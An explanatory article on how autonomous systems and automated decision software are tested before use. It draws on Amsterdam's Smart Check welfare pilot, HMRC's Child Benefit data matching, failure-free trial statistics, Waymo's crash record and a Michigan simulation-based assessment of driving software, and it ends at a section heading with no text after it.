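# Testing autonomous systems before use: how much is enough, and who decides

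## What does testing a machine's decisions before use involve?

Before a machine takes over a decision that people used to make, someone has to find out how well it decides and judge whether that is good enough. The machine may be a self-driving car, a program that reads medical scans, a weapon that picks a target, or software that sorts application forms in a public office. The testing methods come mostly from engineering and statistics. Regulators, officials and sometimes courts judge whether the machine is good enough, and they can disagree about the same test results.

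Amsterdam ran such tests on Smart Check, a program for catching incorrect or fraudulent claims for social assistance. Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. Smart Check was meant to do that first sorting. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations to identify which facts about applicants were associated with errors. It then scored each new application on 15 such facts, including the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and no bias against particular groups.

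The city first ran the program on about eleven months of applications, with no consequences for anyone, and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged. It had wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The developers changed the weight of the training examples until that gap had nearly gone, and in 2023 the city ran the corrected version on nearly 1,600 live applications. The program now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreigners, reversing the earlier bias, and women more often than men. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot.

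### Measurement, value and authority

Arguments about a case like this mix three separate questions: what the evidence shows, what level of performance is acceptable, and who may approve or reject the system.

What the evidence shows is a matter of measurement, though even here there is more than one thing to measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original version of the program:

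| What the tester counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The program treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but treated Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The calculations are all correct, but when two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, narrowing the gap on one measure will widen it on another.

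Choosing which count matters and how large a gap is tolerable is therefore a value judgement. Amsterdam chose the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of groundless investigations evenly. It also had to choose what to compare the machine with. When the city checked its own caseworkers, it found that their mistakes were uneven too, with women and Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often. Trials also cannot settle whether a machine need only do better than the people it replaces or must meet some standard of its own.

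Benefit recipients, who had the most at stake, could object to the project but not veto it. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved it. The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to stop, but the city carried on. Members of the elected city council heard of the pilot only in the month set for its launch. Groot Wassink decided to end it, and openresearch.amsterdam records that the city council agreed the following April.

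A good answer to the first question can keep people from noticing that the others are unanswered. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, matched Child Benefit records against travel data to find claimants who had moved abroad. In a 2024 pilot, 61% of the claimants it investigated were ineligible, a higher rate than its other checks achieved. Before the wider rollout, staff at a workshop dropped an early check of payroll records, mainly because the temporary workers now doing the job lacked the experience to carry it out. HMRC then opened 23,794 enquiries and immediately suspended payment in each case. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) found that no single senior official owned the project and that HMRC had not properly considered how much risk to claimants it would accept. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), has since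 told Parliament's Treasury Committee that about 14,400 of the 23,700 cases closed by late July 2026 involved people who were entitled to the money.

The pilot was sound enough as far as it went. It had tested a different procedure from the one HMRC rolled out.

### The basic terms

An *autonomous system* is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. One example is a drone that inspects an underground mine and, if it loses its signal, retraces its path and lands by itself. *Automated decision software* makes a decision about a person, or in practice settles it. Smart Check, for example, settled who would face an investigation, though it never rejected an application.

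In a written answer (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026), the UK's Department for Work and Pensions denied using artificial intelligence to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The department is, however, testing a model that picks benefit claims for review, with staff making every decision afterwards, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Both statements can be true. But researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab say that only 21% of the department's reviews find a payment error, so for most people reviewed, the harm comes entirely from being picked.

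*Verification* means checking that a system meets its written specification. *Validation* means checking that it does what is needed in the conditions where it will be used. A system can pass verification and fail validation, usually because the specification is incomplete. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes examples of each. In a simulated warehouse, researchers verified that a robot kept the required distance from a human operator. Another team tested a robotic arm for grasping space debris and found that requirements that appeared to be met in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware.

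*Operating conditions* are the places, weather, users and inputs a system is approved for. For vehicles, engineers call them the operational design domain. HMRC's data matching shows how a system can fail at the edge of these conditions. Flight records are fair evidence that someone is still abroad when people fly home, but some Northern Irish claimants flew out from Northern Ireland and returned through Ireland and over the land border, so the data showed them leaving but not coming back. HMRC opened 826 enquiries in Northern Ireland, and 744 of those claimants were eligible.

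An *acceptance criterion* is the result, fixed before the test, that a system must reach before anyone may use it. The choice of criterion does much to determine whether the system is approved. The British government usually expects a fraud project to save at least £3 for every £1 it costs, and HMRC forecast £14 from the pilot. That criterion is clear, but it doesn't limit how many families lose their payments by mistake.

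A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the mine drone, it would list the hazards, such as a collision or an explosion, explain how the drone deals with each, and include the test or analysis that supports each claim. A reader can challenge a particular step in the argument.

### Why decisions are harder to test than components

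Even a simple component can be impossible to test completely. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) gave the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. It has 2<sup>54</sup> possible inputs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, a full test would take more than 10,000 years. The tester can therefore try only a sample of inputs, which may expose a fault but cannot rule one out. Unless a program has few enough possible inputs to try them all, Dijkstra concluded, testing can be used to show the presence of bugs but "never to show their ...". He proposed reasoning from the mechanism's internal structure that it must be correct.

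Dijkstra's multiplier has a complete list of possible inputs, each with an undisputed right answer. No such list exists for the situations a vehicle might meet on a street or the people who might apply for a benefit. Simon Burton, then head of vehicle systems safety at the engineering firm Bosch, raised this problem in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020). He pointed out that road tests alone would need millions of kilometres, and that testers must also somehow argue that they have covered the whole range of operating conditions.

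People may also disagree about the right answer. Amsterdam admitted that its label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been harsher on one group in the past, the training data would record their harsh decisions as correct, and a test that used the same labels would score the program as correct each time it repeated the mistake. The city's decision to have experts re-examine flagged applications was therefore worthwhile, although the experts' judgments could also be disputed.

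Learned software has no complete specification either. A tester can compare a conventional program's behaviour with the rules somebody wrote for it, but the rules in learned software emerge from training on examples that developers supply. Farrell and colleagues observe that most verification needs a specification, and without one it is hard even to define a pass. Dijkstra's remedy is also harder to apply. Amsterdam had deliberately chosen a type of model whose workings people can inspect, yet Lighthouse Reports could only partly explain the pilot's results. A threshold set too low probably caused the excess of flags, but the reversal of the bias remained puzzling.

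Finally, people react to the machine. Claimants who know what triggers a review can adjust their answers, which is presumably why the Department for Work and Pensions keeps some of its model's criteria secret. Staff may rely on a score instead of reading the file. Reactions can also distort the measurement. HMRC's process ended payments to people who did not reply, and in the rollout many claimants received a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. Some of the people HMRC counted as ineligible may instead have given up on the form.

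### The usual order of evidence

Developers generally start with cheap, harmless tests and move towards realistic, riskier ones. Component tests come first, but they give limited evidence about the whole system. Dijkstra pointed out that if each of *N* parts has a probability *p* of being correct, the whole has a probability of roughly *p<sup>N</sup>*, so a program with a hundred parts at 99% has about a 37% chance of being right. Simulation follows, and is best for rare or dangerous situations. Closed trials come next, either on a test track or, as in Amsterdam's first trial, on real files with no consequences. In supervised use, the machine handles live cases while people watch and can overrule it. In limited release, it is put to work on a small scale. HMRC took this step late, capping its enquiries at 50 a week when it restarted them in March 2026 with the payroll check restored.

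The earlier steps are still needed when later ones follow. A pilot of 1,600 applications may not include a rare failure that a simulation could produce in an afternoon, but only contact with real users shows how they behave. In practice, there tends to be less evidence from the more realistic tests. Of the eleven projects that Farrell and colleagues compare, eight relied on simulation and only about half as many on physical or laboratory trials. These are mostly research projects, so the proportions are weak evidence about commercial products.

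Changes to a system complicate testing at every stage. Burton says in the University of York post that changing the function or its surroundings means starting the road tests again. HMRC changed its procedure after the pilot but kept the pilot's forecast.

### Who approves, and two ways to refuse

Approval comes by one of four main routes:

- Self-certification: the maker declares that its product meets the rules, and the regulator may check afterwards.
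- Outside assessment: an independent body examines the product, or the maker's evidence, against the rules.
- Type approval or licensing: a public authority approves the design, or licenses its use, beforehand.
- Sign-off by the user: a senior official of the organisation that will use the machine accepts the risk on its behalf.

Smart Check depended on the last of these, and Groot Wassink was the official. HMRC had no equivalent. A cross-government board recommended the wider rollout, but its remit was data sharing, and it left the handling of claimants to HMRC.

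The person who decides whether to use a machine can refuse because nobody has yet shown that it works. Groot Wassink, for example, refused to use Smart Check because he could not be certain that it would not discriminate. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another twelve months of testing to improve it. Better results might have changed the decision.

The other ground for objecting is that the machine should not decide even if it works. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, doubted that a government may judge citizens' future behaviour from data about the past. For that reason, he thought the city had used every tool that specialists in responsible AI recommend and had still gone ahead with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". The Participation Council objected on both grounds. It disliked the use of an applicant's year of birth, and the developers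 removed age from the model. It also thought that processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and a more accurate program would not have changed that percentage.

Refusing to use a system also has consequences, whatever the reason for refusing. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose biases it had measured.

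## How long must a machine run without failure to prove it is safe?

Anyone who rejects a machine because it hasn't been shown to work should be able to say what evidence would be enough. The simplest evidence is a run of trials without a failure, and a short calculation gives how long the run must be. It may be a few hundred cases for office software, but for cars and aircraft it can take too long to be practical.

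### The failure-free formula

Suppose a machine fails with probability *F* on each trial, where a trial can be a decision, a mile or an hour. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − *F*. If the trials are independent, it gets through *n* in a row with probability (1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A program that errs on 1% of applications has a 37% chance of handling 100 without a mistake, but only a 5% chance of handling 299.

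Now let *F* be the highest failure rate the tester will accept. A machine exactly at that limit will fail at least once in *n* trials with probability

*C* = 1 − (1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup>

and *C* is the *confidence level* of the test. Moving the 1 across and taking logarithms of both sides gives the length of the run:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*)

For small *F*, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, and ln(0.05) is about −3. The tester therefore needs about 3/*F* trials without a failure to reach 95% confidence.

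At a 95% confidence level, a machine exactly at the limit would fail the test 95 times in 100. The probability that a machine which passes is safe also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test, so it may not be 95%.

A program that may get at most 1% of its decisions wrong must make 299 correct decisions in a row to show that it meets this limit. A small team could check that many. Amsterdam's live pilot of Smart Check covered nearly 1,600 applications. If every decision had been right, the city could have claimed an error rate of at most about 1 in 530.

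In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) quote a common requirement for aircraft systems of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing that a system meets it takes about 3 billion hours of operation without failure, or some 340,000 years. Even if a system met this requirement, they estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

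A machine can also pass after a failure if the test is longer. When failures are rare and the tester expects *m* of them, the chance of seeing none is e<sup>−*m*</sup> and the chance of seeing exactly one is *m*e<sup>−*m*</sup>. For 95% confidence with one death allowed, these two probabilities must add up to 0.05, which makes *m* about 4.74. At the American death rate, that means 435 million miles instead of the 275 million required with no deaths. Allowing a second death raises the requirement to about 578 million.

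The tester has to choose how many deaths to allow before the test starts. Suppose a developer plans for 275 million miles, has one death, and only then asks to continue to 435 million. A fleet whose true death rate is exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

Machines that are safer than human drivers can also fail the test. A fleet twice as safe would have a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and a fleet ten times as safe would still have a 26% chance. A regulator who requires a run with no deaths will therefore reject many machines that would have saved lives.

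### Why cars cannot simply drive their way to proof

Kalra and Paddock calculated these figures for the research organisation RAND in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour. The fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year and take 12.5 years to reach 275 million.

A run without failure gives only an upper limit on the death rate. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%, and how far to show that this rate is 20% lower than human drivers'. Their answers are below, with the time the same fleet would need in brackets.

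| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
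| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The precision of a measured failure rate depends on how many failures the tester has counted. To measure a death rate to within 20%, the tester must count (1.96/0.2)<sup>2</sup>, or about 96, deaths, where 1.96 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95% confidence. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. A safer fleet's death rate is harder to measure because the fleet must drive even farther to produce 96 deaths.

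The 11 billion miles in the last row give a fleet that really is 20% better an 80% chance of demonstrating it. With 5 billion miles, the chance is 50%. A fleet that is 5% better would need 215 billion miles, because a small difference is hard to distinguish from random variation. All these figures are based on a fixed, known human death rate, but that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

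The required distance also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock report that car makers sometimes use 50% for vehicle components. At that level, 64 million miles without a death would be enough, but a fleet whose true death rate was exactly at the limit would pass the test half the time.

Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure, as the table shows. They can be used to estimate the death rate only if the machine's crashes are fatal about as often as human drivers' crashes, and a machine might have few small accidents and an occasional terrible one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that road testing alone could not establish the death rate before release. They called for other methods alongside it, including simulation and pilot studies.

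### Aircraft software and the search for a shortcut

The same problem had troubled aviation for decades. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail on average once in about 10 billion hours. The two NASA engineers calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure:

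| Copies running at once | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure gives a very poor estimate of the failure rate, so a proper test would have to run even longer. They thought such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies at once.

Programmers can also learn from their repairs, since a program fails less often after they fix each bug. *Reliability growth models* fit a curve to this improvement and extend it into the future. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. One of them failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, it would reach the aircraft standard after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. For the other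 five programs, finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates also assume that the curve holds far beyond the data.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that repairs improve reliability less as testing continues, because frequent faults show up early and the ones that remain are rare. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, though most reliability growth models assume it doesn't.

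Another proposed shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine their outputs by vote. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail on one input in a million. But some inputs are hard for every team, so failures tend to coincide. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which extra versions improved reliability by much less than independence would imply. Measuring how often the versions fail together would take as long as testing a single program.

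### The exception for slow decisions

Butler and Finelli allow one way out. What counts in their calculation is the number of inputs, and some systems receive very few. A flight-control program processes at least ten a second. A system that gets one a day will have received only a few thousand after ten years, and if each test takes a tenth of a second, a computer can run through those in minutes. For the same target of one failure in a billion ten-hour periods, they calculate:

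| Inputs in normal use | Expected test time, at 0.1 seconds per test |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They doubted that this would help much in their own field, where slower systems usually take longer to process each input. But much office decision software fits the exception well. A program that scores benefit claims can rerun thousands of old files overnight, and its acceptable error rate is usually closer to one in a hundred than one in a billion.

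The obstacle is that somebody must determine whether each answer was right, which Butler and Finelli mention only briefly. If an expert needs 20 minutes per file, checking 299 files takes about 100 hours. To show an error rate below 1 in 100,000, the expert would have to check 300,000 files, which is roughly sixty years of full-time work. Expert time is therefore the main constraint on testing office software. Even a 1% error limit would permit about 238 mistakes across HMRC's 23,794 Child Benefit enquiries.

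### What earlier evidence can buy

So far the tester has known only how the machine ran. In practice there are also design documents, inspections and experience with similar machines. The tester can take account of these with Bayesian statistics, starting with a probability, called the *prior*, based on what is already known and updating it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini first worked out the case of an assessor with no prior knowledge. After *t* hours without a failure, the assessor should give even odds on the machine lasting another *t* hours. To give even odds on a billion more hours, the assessor must therefore watch it run for a billion hours without a failure. An assessor who needs a million hours but can test for only a thousand must have practically believed before the test that the machine would last a million.

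A developer might base such a belief on a method that has always worked. Littlewood and Strigini show that, if we again start from ignorance, the chance of success in the next project after *n* successes in *n* projects is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 90% after eight successes in eight projects.

An assessor can seldom justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, for instance a 90% probability that a car meets its design goal. The method then finds the prior that is least favourable to the car among all those consistent with this statement.

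In their main example the goal is a death rate one hundredth of the human one, and the assessor is 90% sure that the car achieves it. The least favourable possibility for the other 10% is a death rate just above the human one, since such a car is bad but takes longest to give itself away. The odds on the safe car therefore start at 9 to 1. For 95% confidence they must reach 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the 275 million in the classical calculation. An assessor who is only 10% sure starts at odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million. (The two kinds of 95% are different, because here the figure is the probability that the car itself is good enough.)

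The saving depends entirely on the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this figure could rest on a simple safety subsystem that is separate from the learned software and that engineers can verify by conventional means. They would also look at how many similar systems, once verified, turned out to be free of safety faults. But each of those earlier systems would have to drive about 27 billion miles on the road to demonstrate a death rate one hundredth of the human one. For now the 90% has to come from engineering judgement, and a sceptic may reasonably dispute it.

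One death raises the distance required by the same formula from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because the assessor had claimed to be nearly certain that the car would almost never kill anyone, and a death is strong evidence against that claim.

Developers have often pointed to *disengagements*, when a human safety driver takes over from the car or the car hands control back. These are far more frequent than crashes, and their rate has fallen over the years. Zhao and colleagues found growth models useful for forecasting disengagements but object to using the trend as evidence of safety. The number of disengagements depends on the driver as well as the car, because nervous drivers intervene when nothing is wrong and inattentive ones miss dangers that happen to pass. As the car improves, the driver may trust it more and watch it less, which lowers the count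 even if the remaining dangers are still there. A company judged by its disengagements also has a reason to discourage them. Finally, a falling trend over past versions gives no assurance about the latest update, which may be worse, and the forecast would not reflect the change until the next failure.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Since 2016, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, has accumulated the kind of mileage that Kalra and Paddock thought impractical. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives its total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million. Waymo therefore drove about 100 million miles in six months, which would have taken the imaginary fleet of 100 cars more than four years.

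Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most. Crashes with any injury were 82% less frequent, and those with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent. The published percentages imply about 3 of these serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. That gap is too large to be due to chance. With 3 observed, the true rate is at most about 13% of the human rate at 95% confidence, if the human rate is estimated correctly.

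Waymo did this analysis itself. Anyone can download the data, and peer-reviewed journals have published the methods, but Waymo staff wrote much of that research. The comparison leaves out freeways, where the company says it has driven too little to draw conclusions. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures don't show how Waymo compares with careful drivers.

The timing of these miles matters more to anyone who must approve a machine, because most of them were driven after the cars went into service. In 2020, when the public service in Phoenix began, Waymo cars drove 74,000 miles there without a driver. Even with no serious crashes, that distance could have ruled out only a rate worse than one per 25,000 miles, while human drivers on the company's benchmark have about one per 5 million. Waymo had driven many more miles with safety drivers, but their job is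 to prevent the crashes that the test would count. Waymo calls the crash figures "retrospective validation" and says that it uses a safety case to decide on each release. The record is good evidence that its past release decisions turned out well, but nobody could have had that evidence when making them.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used the crash reports that operators must send to the federal government, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Many describe scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, so they read the descriptions and kept only the crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. They then compared the driverless Waymo crashes in this group with police records for human drivers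 in the same areas.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes of the type studied over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. They had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate in Phoenix (by 76%), Los Angeles (71%) and San Francisco (35%). In Austin it was 4% higher, but Collision Repair Mag notes that the researchers had only about 555,000 Waymo miles there. At the overall human rate, about two crashes would be expected over that distance, too few to conclude anything.

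The IIHS comparison is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage data. No national rule requires operators to publish this data, and other companies release little or none. The comparison also excludes freeways. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

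*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an analysis of the federal reports from all operators, raises two further difficulties. In about half of the driverless crashes, the car had nobody inside to hurt. Human drivers' crashes are much more likely to injure someone, and empty cars explain about 42% of that difference. Waymo replies to this kind of objection that airbags fire whether or not the car is occupied, and crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less frequent. Jang also found that operators' descriptions often omit facts recorded elsewhere on the form, such as police involvement, so researchers who rely on the descriptions may miss crashes that ought to count. Neither difficulty seems large enough to reverse the result for injuries.

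Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reported three by late August 2026. In two of them, human drivers rear-ended empty Waymo cars. In the third, in Dallas that month, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo was not considered at fault in any of them.

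Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of the 275 million that a test without deaths would require. But those miles include two fatal crashes, not counting the Dallas crash, which came after the June cut-off. If each of the two killed one person, the requirement is about 578 million miles. Crashes that other people caused are counted because the human death rate includes them too. Anyone who removes them from Waymo's record must also remove them from the human rate, which lowers the benchmark and lengthens the test. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistical conclusion about deaths.

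### When the formula no longer applies

The calculations above assume that the trials represent the conditions in which people will later use the machine. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and troublesome at another. Waymo's figures come from cities with little or no snow, and more miles in Phoenix will not show how the cars handle a Boston winter. Jang estimated how much weight insurers should give each city's own crash record, relative to the average of all cities, when setting a price. The weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even in a city where Waymo already operates, the local record should count for less than the all-city average.

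The formula also applies only to a machine that doesn't change, so strictly the count of miles restarts with every software update. Waymo's 271.3 million miles span many software versions. Waymo gives three reasons for combining them: recent miles make up most of the total, smaller groups would give less certain results, and researchers do the same with other safety technology. Combining them is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but the total is weaker evidence for the safety of the current version, which has driven only part of those miles.

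Zhao and colleagues calculate how much evidence an assessor can carry over from an old version to a new one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles from their example, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new one is no worse. The new version then needs another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

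Finally, the formula multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if one failure does not make another more likely. Road deaths violate this assumption whenever a crash kills several people. A faulty map or a bad update can affect every car in a fleet at once, and 100 cars that share a fault do not provide 100 independent tests of it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes independence from one mile to the next and leave the correction to future work.

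In office software, failures cluster among people who have something in common, as HMRC's did among Northern Irish claimants who came home over the land border. A tester could have checked 299 cases from the rest of the United Kingdom and found no mistakes.

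## Can simulation and engineering argument replace running time?

A developer who cannot wait for 275 million miles without a death can turn to simulation and engineering argument. Developers can simulate thousands of dangerous situations in a day without hurting anyone, and engineers can argue for the system's safety from its design and the way they built it. Both approaches can shorten the wait, but they rest on assumptions that somebody has to defend.

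### Making rare events common

Simulation alone doesn't reduce the number of miles a test needs, because if simulated traffic is as safe as real traffic, crashes are just as rare in it. *Importance sampling* reduces the miles needed by making dangerous events far more common in the simulation than on the road. The tester then scales down each result to correct for the exaggeration.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of some course of events *x* on real roads, and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered simulation. Each time *x* comes up, the tester counts it with the weight

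*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

If an event happens once in a million runs of a simulation, a tester needs about 100 million runs to see it 100 times, which is enough to measure its rate with a standard error of 10%. If the tester alters the simulation so that the event happens once in 100 runs, seeing it 100 times takes only about 10,000 runs. The event is now 10,000 times more common, so the tester corrects for this by counting each sighting as 1/10,000 of an event. The 100 sightings then add up to 0.01 events in 10,000 runs, which is the original rate of one in a million.

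This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that if many testers repeated the exercise, the average of their answers would be the true rate. But the test needs 10,000 times fewer runs only if the tester knows in advance which events are dangerous. Suppose the machine has a second fault, also with a probability of one in a million, which the altered simulation still produces only at its natural rate. The true failure rate is now two in a million. In 10,000 runs, the second fault has about a 1% chance of appearing. Ninety-nine testers in a hundred will therefore report about one in a million, half the true rate, and nothing in their results will show the error. The hundredth will see the fault once, with a weight of about 1, and report about 101 in a million, which brings the average of the hundred reports to the true rate.

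### The Michigan assessment

Researchers at the University of Michigan have built importance sampling into an assessment that an outside body could carry out without seeing a car's software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competency test modelled on the human driving test and a traffic test that estimates a crash rate. *Part II* (2026) reports the results of both tests on Autoware, an open-source driving program popular with researchers.

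The competency test covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. For that skill, the team extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic to find out what gaps and speed differences occur. They graded the possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake, compared with how hard human drivers had braked. They dropped the trivial cases and those where a crash was unavoidable, and sampled the riskier ones more densely. The full test has 783 cases across the 14 skills. Autoware attempted each case three times in simulation, and a single collision meant it failed that skill.

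Autoware passed six: cut-ins, following another car, a vehicle edging over from the next lane, a pedestrian at a crosswalk, a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, and traffic lights. It failed the other eight:

| Skill | Cases | Attempts ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that edges into the lane | 51 | 71% |
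| Responding to a left-turning vehicle | 99 | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle joining a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Joining a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Responding to a right-turning vehicle | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% |

A pass meant only that there was no collision. Autoware overreacted to 81% of the cut-ins, and Liu and colleagues warn that braking harder than other drivers expect can cause a rear-end crash.

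For the traffic test, the team simulated Mcity, the university's test track, including its six signalled junctions and three roundabouts. They filled it with simulated drivers who behave like people in recorded traffic and occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle. Before adding Autoware, the team compared the simulation's crash rate with Michigan's crash records. The simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in the records.

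Liu and colleagues had adjusted how often the simulated drivers made each kind of mistake until the mix of crashes resembled the real one, so the close match is partly a result of that adjustment. They also had no real data to check the simulated traffic's density, speeds or waits at traffic lights against.

To speed up the test, the program estimates which vehicle around the car is most likely to make a move that causes a crash. It makes that vehicle's dangerous moves more common and leaves the other vehicles' behavior unchanged. The weight for a whole lap is the product of the weights at every moment. Since the tester cannot see how the car makes decisions, the program predicts crashes with a model of a human driver in the car's place, so it concentrates on situations that would be dangerous for a person. If the car has a weakness that people lack, like the second fault in the example above,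 the program may seldom trigger it. The method has a setting meant to limit the harm from such wrong predictions.

From about 3,500 laps, the team estimated that Autoware crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times as often as human drivers. This figure excludes crashes caused by failing to see something, because the team gave Autoware the exact positions of everything around it. Autoware is also research software, and the team does not expect it to match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

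Autoware is also an easy case for importance sampling. At one crash every 332 miles, about 32,000 miles of plain simulation would produce the 96 crashes needed to measure the rate to within 20%. A car as safe as a human driver would need about 32 million miles. Importance sampling is useful for cars that crash so rarely, and the Autoware result is little evidence of how well it works for them.

The test also found faults that don't depend on the exact crash rate. When another car edged into a small roundabout at the wrong moment, Autoware tried to replan its path and got stuck. The team reported this to the developers, who fixed it. On roundabouts where it had priority, Autoware also failed to slow for cars that were clearly not going to stop.

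The physical tests covered very little, as the team acknowledges. On the track, a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all five cases with a dummy car turning left and all five with a dummy child crossing away from a crosswalk. Even if these had been random trials, ten passes would only rule out failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. The team also drove a Lincoln fitted with Autoware for several laps among virtual cars, again giving the software their positions directly, and saw various crashes like those in the simulation.

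### What a simulator leaves out

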